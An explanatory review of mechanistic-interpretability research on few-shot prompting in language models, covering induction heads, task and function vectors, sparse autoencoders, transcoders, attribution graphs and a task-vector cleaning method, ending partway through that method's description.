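# Sparse-autoencoder and circuit-tracing studies of few-shot prompting in large language models

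## What is few-shot prompting, and what was known about how models do it?

Few-shot prompting is a way of getting a language model to do a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new input for the model to complete. A prompt for the task of finding opposites might read:

> hot → cold, big → small, fast →

A capable model continues with "slow". Nobody has told it what the task is. It does the task using information in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers call this in-context learning. The ability drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers have been trying to work out how models do it ever since. Since 2024, some have used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into pieces a person can inspect. Earlier studies used blunter methods but still found out more than one might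 expect.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tokens in few-shot prompts by role. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the input tokens are "hot", "big" and "fast", the output tokens are "cold" and "small", and the arrows are separator tokens. The final arrow matters most because the model predicts the next token from its internal state at that position.

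### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that several of the studies below use, has 28 of them. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at some position after layer $\ell$, then

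$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

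Because the stream is a sum, researchers can remove or replace one head's term and measure how the score of "slow" changes. The final arrow's vector initially contains no information about "hot → cold". Any information it later contains about the examples must have come through attention heads, so early work concentrated on them.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning comes from one kind of attention head, the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. Given [A][B] … [A], it raises the logit of [B]. This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position holds information about A. At the second A, the induction head attends to B's position because it holds information about a preceding A, and copies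 B into the prediction. This works even on random tokens, so it can't depend on memorised phrases.

The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning was strong for small models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models of many sizes, this measure jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4, in the same narrow window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot fit the two-head circuit, did not show this jump unless the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough. Disabling the induction heads in small models without MLPs removed almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for large models and called their evidence there correlational.

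Literal copying gets the running example wrong. At the last arrow, an induction head attends to whatever followed the earlier arrows and so promotes "cold" and "small", but the correct answer, "slow", is nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that larger models use a fuzzier version of the rule, matching tokens that are similar in some internal space, and they found heads that behave this way. One matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number marks a combination of categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. But that head still copies a number already in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, keeps the core idea of retrieval by matching context but describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models.

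### Label words as anchors

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced how information from the examples reaches the final position in GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL. The models were classifying text, and each example paired a text with a label such as "positive". Information from each example collects at its label word, which is the example's output token, in the early layers, and the final position draws on the label words in the later layers.

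They tested the first half by blocking attention from the label words to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' predictions a great deal, but doing it in the last five, or applying the block to random other words, made little difference. For the second half, they showed that in deep layers the final position's attention to each label word is a good predictor of which label the model will output. When they kept the internal states of the label words and dropped the rest of the examples, the models lost only a little accuracy.

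If the same holds in the running example, the residual stream at "cold" contains the finished pair "hot → cold". This is an extrapolation, because the answers in these classification tasks came from a short list of labels already shown in the prompt.

### Task vectors

In October 2023, two groups independently reported that the demonstrated task could be extracted from a model as a single vector. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran a model on a few examples followed by a dummy query, an unrelated input used to keep the real query out of the vector. They saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. Then they gave the model a bare prompt such as "fast →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot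 prompting, compared with 10–20% for the bare prompt alone.

They also tested the vector on prompts whose examples showed a conflicting task. When the examples mapped verbs to their past tense and they inserted the vector for turning verbs into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the vector a little under 80% of the time.

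Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector for a task $t$ from attention heads as follows.

1. Run the model on many few-shot prompts for the task and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $a$ $\bar a^t$.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and run the model again.
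3. In that shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. This is the head's indirect effect: $f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$, where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ gives the model's output probabilities.
4. Average the effect over prompts and tasks, keep the heads with the largest values (10 of the 448 in GPT-J), and add up their average outputs for task $t$. The sum is the vector.

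To use it, they added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples. So the vector alone restores 57.5% of GPT-J's few-shot ability. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gives an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

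Todd and colleagues called their vector a function vector. Later papers often use that name interchangeably with "task vector", but the methods for computing the two are not equally effective. When Todd and colleagues tried a simpler method, averaging the whole residual stream at the last token and adding the result to GPT-J, accuracy without examples reached only 9.5%. The usual practice, as Kharlapenko and colleagues describe it, is much like this simpler method. It averages the residual stream over arrow tokens, across many prompts for a task, at one well-chosen middle layer. They chose layer 12 in Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google.

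### Which heads matter?

By 2024, one account of in-context learning relied on copying and another on a transferable representation of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these accounts in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every attention head for induction, using its attention pattern on repeated random tokens, and for its function-vector effect, using Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% of heads on the two scores barely overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. The scores were still correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

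That correlation had made earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy severely. Induction heads mattered more on the older measure, the gap between early-token and late-token prediction, in all but the smallest models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from two groups using the same name for different measurements. Many function-vector heads began training with high induction scores and changed type later, but no heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

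The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the score used to pick them already measures their effect on correct few-shot answers, whereas the induction score only measures attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for picking heads and for testing them, which prevents leakage but doesn't remove this advantage. Still, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking. Removing function-vector heads hurts few-shot performance more than removing induction heads in all three models it compares, two of which have unusual layer arrangements.

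Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three small Pythia models and found that some of them make the correct answer less likely. Removing these opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one setting, the supporting and opposing groups almost cancelled out, so removing both barely changed the average score. One group opposed the correct answer on a number-rule task but supported it on an antonym task. The tasks were hard for these models (54.6% correct on a two-way choice, in one case), so the effect may differ in size in stronger models.

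### Recognising a task and learning one

Examples can help a model even when their pairings are useless. In the table above, GPT-J gets 5.5% right with no examples and 39.1% with shuffled examples. The kinds of words in the examples are often enough for the model to select a task it learned in training.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. It depends on which inputs and outputs appear in the examples, but not on how they are paired. Task learning means picking up a mapping that training did not supply, which requires the pairings. They separated the two on 16 classification datasets, giving the examples random labels to isolate recognition. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, and removed all wording that hinted at the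 task.

With random labels, accuracy was above chance even in models of 350 million parameters, and it stayed roughly the same with larger models or more examples. Small models did poorly with arbitrary symbols, but accuracy rose with both model size and number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate with arbitrary symbols as with the ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues concede that the distinction is not sharp, since a model might handle a "new" mapping by relating it to a pattern it already has.

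Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind the two abilities, mostly in Llama 3 8B. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of predictions that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most predictions were still valid labels. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, as knowing which labels are available. A model with only this ability would guess among the labels at random.

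Yang and colleagues also found that induction heads overlap heavily with recognition heads, and that removing induction heads greatly reduced performance. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result. Part of the reason may be that in classification the right answer is usually one of the labels already in the prompt, so copying is more useful.

The task-vector papers use tasks such as antonyms, capitals, translation and verb tenses, nearly all of which will have appeared in a model's training data. A vector that restores accuracy on these tasks is therefore good evidence about how models recognize familiar tasks, but much weaker evidence about how they learn new ones.

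### What a task vector leaves unexplained

Later work suggested that the vector also depends on the format of the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. When they added the multiple-choice antonym vector to a prompt ending in "salty →", the token that gained most was an opening bracket. The vector had carried over the format of its source prompts, either along with the task or instead of it.

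In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer can produce vectors at the arrow tokens that are weighted sums of the examples. They conjectured that an inserted task vector acts like one blended example. If so, some mappings should be too complex for a single vector to convey. They constructed such mappings, and task vectors failed on them in real language models too. The failures are evidence about how much a task vector can hold, but they don't identify what any particular vector contains.

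Hendel and colleagues said they could not explain how the model forms the vector or uses it. The antonym vector is a long list of numbers that makes a model produce antonyms. Nobody could identify the part that represents "opposite", or separate it from the part that represents "one English word after an arrow" and from whatever the averaging left behind. Nor could anyone trace how "hot → cold" and "big → small" had produced the vector.

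## How do sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs describe a computation?

Reading the antonym vector one number at a time mostly fails to explain it, because a single number in an activation vector tends to respond to many unrelated things, as does a single neuron in an MLP. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that has more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing many concepts.

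We can think of each concept as a direction. A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. These interfere with one another a little, which is tolerable if only a few are in use at once. In this picture, the vector at the final arrow is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers don't know the list in advance, so they train a second, much simpler network to find it.

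### Sparse autoencoders

That network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers collect a great many activation vectors from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each of them from a few entries in a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

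The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores $x$ for one feature, and $\sigma$ sets the low scores to zero. The result is $f(x)$, the list of feature activations. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction $v_i$ by its activation and adds up the results. The two $b$ terms are learned constants.

The simplest $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. These dictionaries use a variant called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, replaces values below it with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each dictionary has between about 16,000 and a million features and is trained with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time.

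Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the second term, a dictionary this large could reconstruct $x$ perfectly from a dense mixture of features that no one could interpret. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations for $S$, but an SAE can lower that sum by shrinking every activation a little. Using the number of active features instead avoids this problem.

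The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full description of an activation is

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. In a circuit, researchers keep this remainder as a single unexplained item, the error node. It may contain concepts for which the dictionary has no entry, and the model may well depend on them.

Training does not assign a meaning to a feature, so a person or another language model labels it after looking at the passages of text where it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

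### Transcoders

An SAE lists the features present at one place in the model, but it doesn't show how the features in one layer produce the features in a later one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical SAE feature involves many neurons in the MLP between those layers, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one feature on another therefore depends on the rest of the input. Researchers can measure this effect for one prompt, but the measurement may not hold for the next.

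Their solution was to replace the MLP. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ its feature activations. With transcoders in place, the contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is

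$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder row of feature $j$. The first factor changes from prompt to prompt. The second depends only on the weights, so it holds for every input.

Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in the same layer of Pythia-410M, and tried to interpret each without knowing its origin. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The test was small and the researchers were the judges, but they found no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

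A cross-layer transcoder goes a step further. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at the AI company Anthropic, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

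where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$.

Researchers use cross-layer transcoders because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph hides that loop. If the original model contains the loop too, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

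### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a subnetwork that accounts for one behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) showed how to build one from SAE features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers".

The researchers first trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They then rewrote each activation as the sum of its SAE features and the SAE's reconstruction error. This doesn't change the activation's value, but it makes each feature and each error term a separate part of the model's computation that they can alter on its own.

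Next they needed a number to explain. They took a clean prompt ("The teacher"), a patch prompt ("The teachers") and a metric $m$, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Like Todd and colleagues with attention heads, they scored each node $a$ by its indirect effect, here the change in $m$ on the clean prompt when $a$ takes its value from the patch prompt:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a := a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

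If there is no natural second prompt, they set $a$ to zero instead. The same method works for few-shot prompts. For example, the clean prompt could be "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the patch prompt could demonstrate another task, and the metric could be the log-probability of "slow".

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, and there are far too many nodes. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once by assuming that $m$ changes in a straight line:

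$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the slope of the metric with respect to $a$. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough for every node. The weakness is that the slope at the starting point can be misleading. Integrated gradients averages the slope at $N$ points between the two values:

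$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\Big)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

with $\alpha$ running over $0, \tfrac1N, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}$. To invent a case, suppose that $m$ rises one for one with a feature's activation up to 1 and is flat beyond that. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the patch run, so the true effect is −1. The slope at 3 is zero, and attribution patching gives 0. Integrated gradients with ten points gives −1.2, which is much closer.

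Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients with $N = 10$, which was practical because their model was small.

They kept the nodes whose estimated effect, averaged over many prompt pairs, was above a threshold in absolute size. Then they connected them. For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, the estimate is

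$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d\;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Read from the right, this is how far $u$ moves, times how much $d$ moves in response, times how much the metric moves in response to $d$. Some of the influence between two successive residual-stream nodes travels through attention and MLP nodes that have edges of their own. The method subtracts those routes to avoid counting their influence twice, replacing $\nabla_u d$ with $\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d\,\nabla_u k$, where $k$ runs over the nodes in between. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

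### Faithfulness

A circuit made this way could still be a poor account of the behaviour. To check, Marks and colleagues leave only the circuit active and measure how much of the performance remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric when every node outside the circuit $C$ is held at its dataset average, $m(M)$ is the average metric for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average metric when every node is held at its dataset average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than holding every node at its average. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, as some function-vector heads do.

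On this measure, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the agreement behaviour, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is an entire vector. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

They also labelled some circuits by hand. One dealt with sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry that information past it, and others promote singular or plural verbs. This account is clear and believable, but the researchers had to set a high threshold to keep the circuit down to 86 nodes, and its faithfulness was 0.21, which means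 it explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

The choice of average in this formula matters a great deal for few-shot prompting. If every prompt in the dataset demonstrates antonyms, the average activation at the final arrow is very nearly an antonym task vector, because a task vector is itself an average of this kind. A circuit could then omit every feature that represents the task and still score well, since the averages would supply the missing task information. A faithfulness score for a few-shot circuit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the missing nodes.

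Researchers also disagree about whether learned dictionaries are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues compared both kinds of transcoder with raw neurons, ignoring weakly active neurons, and found the transcoders substantially better on all their measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. Their conflict with Marks and colleagues may be partly due to different definitions, because Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream. A clear practical advantage of neurons is that they leave no reconstruction error.

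### Attribution graphs

The method of Ameisen and colleagues explains one output on one prompt. It makes the model's computation linear, so that each feature's input is a sum of identifiable terms. The method has six steps.

1. Substitute transcoders for the MLPs. This gives the replacement model, which only approximates the original.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record two things: how much each attention head attends to each position, and the number by which each layer divides the residual stream to normalise its size. Freeze both at the recorded values.
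3. At every layer and position, add an error node equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The result, called the local replacement model, now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
4. Compute an edge between every pair of connected nodes.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
6. Test what remains by changing features in the original model.

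The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

In the weight, $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is what the target reads, and $J_{\ell}$ sums the effects of every path between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For an error node, the error vector replaces $a_s d_s^{\ell}$. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

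Because everything between features is now linear, a target's total input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Because the attribution graph freezes attention patterns, it can show what information a head moved from "cold" to the final arrow in a few-shot prompt, but not why the head attended to "cold".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. Powers of $A$ give the strength of longer paths, so the total influence of each node on each other node is

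$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the procedure keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt where the model has to finish an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a less strict one left 236.

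Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the share of the input to nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths that start at the prompt, rather than at an error node, and run all the way to the output.

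A researcher then labels the surviving features and groups similar ones by hand into "supernodes". This takes judgement, and it is easy to make mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they first mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for "a sum ending in 5". They could correct the label because two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Researchers cannot check a feature that seems to mean "opposite" against every possible input.

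An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this prompt had a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

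Some of these tests provide less evidence than they seem to. With attention frozen, a direct edge from feature A to feature B is almost certain to pass, because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. Effects further downstream are more informative, such as whether changing A also changes a feature two steps later or the final answer. Researchers often have to set features to values well beyond their natural range to change an output, which suggests that the features found are only part of the mechanism.

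An attribution graph's edges are exact, but only for the local replacement model, while a sparse feature circuit's edges are estimates. In their sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues do not freeze attention, so their node scores include effects that come from changing where a head attends. Their circuits also average over a dataset, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare attribution graphs to "execution traces": a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. Similarly, one graph can show how a model got "slow" from one prompt, but a claim about how it produces antonyms in general would need many graphs.

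### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a researcher has a set of antonym prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and uses the score of the correct answer minus the score of a synonym as the metric. The full model averages 4.0. With every node stuck at its average, the figure is 0.5. With only a 60-node circuit active, it is 3.3. The faithfulness is

$$\frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.8$$

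Suppose that some of the 60 nodes are error nodes, and that the metric drops to 1.9 when the researcher removes them from the circuit. Faithfulness falls to $1.4 / 3.5 = 0.4$, so half of the original circuit's faithfulness depended on nodes that nobody can interpret.

The researcher also draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. In that graph, a feature that promotes opposites at the final arrow has five incoming edges.

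| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on "cold" | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Feature on "small" | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Feature on "fast" | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Feature that promotes repeating a word | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 1.5 |

The edges add up to 5.0, which is the feature's input. Their absolute values add up to 6.0, so the error node's share is $1.5 / 6.0 = 25\%$. The readable sources supply only 3.5, so if the feature's threshold is 4.0, the feature would not be active without the error node.

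### Open tools

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate about 3,800 hours. Most groups therefore depend on dictionaries that others have trained and released.

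Google's *Gemma Scope* provides sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma 2 models. Its successor (McDougall et al.) provides SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free software library that researchers can use to turn dictionaries into graphs. It implements Anthropic's method for models of up to 14 billion parameters; the largest model in earlier open work had 2 billion. The transcoders are often much bigger than the model they describe, so the library loads most of their weights from disk only when required. Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat the Dallas experiment in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and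 set the California features to ten times their original strength. This reduced the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer, at 30%.

The website Neuronpedia runs the same library in a browser for Gemma 2 2B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, so users don't need to program. They had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen wrote their part of the joint review.

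Training has become easier too. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trains cross-layer transcoders, and used it on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Training a dictionary with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. Their demonstration graph shows how the older GPT-2 completes 'The opposite of "large" is', a prompt that names the task and gives no examples. The same tools work with few-shot prompts. One that Ameisen and colleagues used while developing their method was "grass: green sky: blue corn: yellow carrot: orange strawberry:".

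## Which features tell the model to carry out a task?

One way to see what the antonym vector contains is to run it through an SAE and list the active features. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this on task vectors from Gemma 1 2B, they got more than ten active features per vector on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The reconstructed vectors were also noticeably worse than the originals at making the model do the task. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, a 2024 forum report by members of the same group, had already described a more extreme case in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. A reconstruction had around 100 active features, and the reconstructed vector for English-to-Spanish translation had almost no effect.

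### Why the direct route fails

An SAE is trained on single activation vectors, but a task vector is an average of many, and an average of sparse vectors is not sparse. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others. Its activation in the average is 0.5. Every other feature that was active on only a few of the prompts also appears in the average, so the encoder receives a blend unlike anything in its training data.

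Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two further problems with vectors made by subtraction. They took Gemma 2 2B's average activation on answers that accept correction and subtracted its average on answers that don't. Encoding this vector gave nearly the same features as encoding a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had an activation of 95 for the real vector and 89 for the zeros. One problem was that the vector was so small that the encoder's learned constants outweighed it. The other was that the subtraction had removed components that all activations share and that the constants are meant to cancel, so scaling the vector up did not help.

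The other problem is that subtraction can leave a negative amount of a feature, which an SAE cannot represent. The SAE either gives that feature a value of zero or activates another feature that points in roughly the opposite direction.

Only part of this applies to task vectors. A plain average over arrow tokens involves no subtraction, so it should keep the shared components and need no negative amounts. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried encoding each arrow token separately and then averaging the feature activations, which gives the encoder only familiar inputs. As a starting point for the method described below, this worked about as well as averaging first. Some of the clutter therefore probably comes from the residual stream itself, which holds much besides the task at an arrow. In Phi-3, the task-related features were buried among features for repeated patterns and "dense" features,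 which are active on a large share of all text.

The group also tried inference-time optimisation, which discards the SAE's encoder and searches its dictionary directly for a small set of features whose weighted sum comes close to the vector. They used gradient pursuit, which picks the strongest features first. For some Phi-3 vectors, the first 30 or so features it picked were dense. In Gemma 1 2B, they could not preserve the vector's effect with only a small number of features.

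The method sometimes works. In a follow-up post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, the researchers used just two features to rebuild a vector that controls whether Phi-3 refuses harmful requests, and the rebuilt vector worked better than the original. The same approach failed on sycophancy vectors in two Gemma models. The method's weakness is that it optimizes for closeness to the vector, and a feature can make up much of a vector's length while contributing nothing to the antonym task.

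### Task vector cleaning

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore developed task vector cleaning, which looks for a few features that make the model do the task, whether or not their sum resembles the original vector.

1. Run the model on 16 few-shot prompts with 16 examples each, and average the residual stream at the arrows of one layer. This gives the task vector $v_{tv}$.
2. Encode $v_{tv}$ with the SAE. The feature activations become the starting values of a list of weights, $\theta$.
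3. Decode $\theta$ with the SAE into a vector $v_\theta = \sum_i \theta_i v_i + b_{\text{dec}}$.
4. Add $v_\theta$ to the residual stream at the arrow in prompts with no worked examples, such as "fast →", and measure how well the model predicts the correct output. The training set has 24 input-output pairs.
5. Adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to lower the loss below, leaving the model and the SAE unchanged.
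6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the number of non-zero weights has stayed the same for 50 steps, or until 1,000 steps have passed.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1$$

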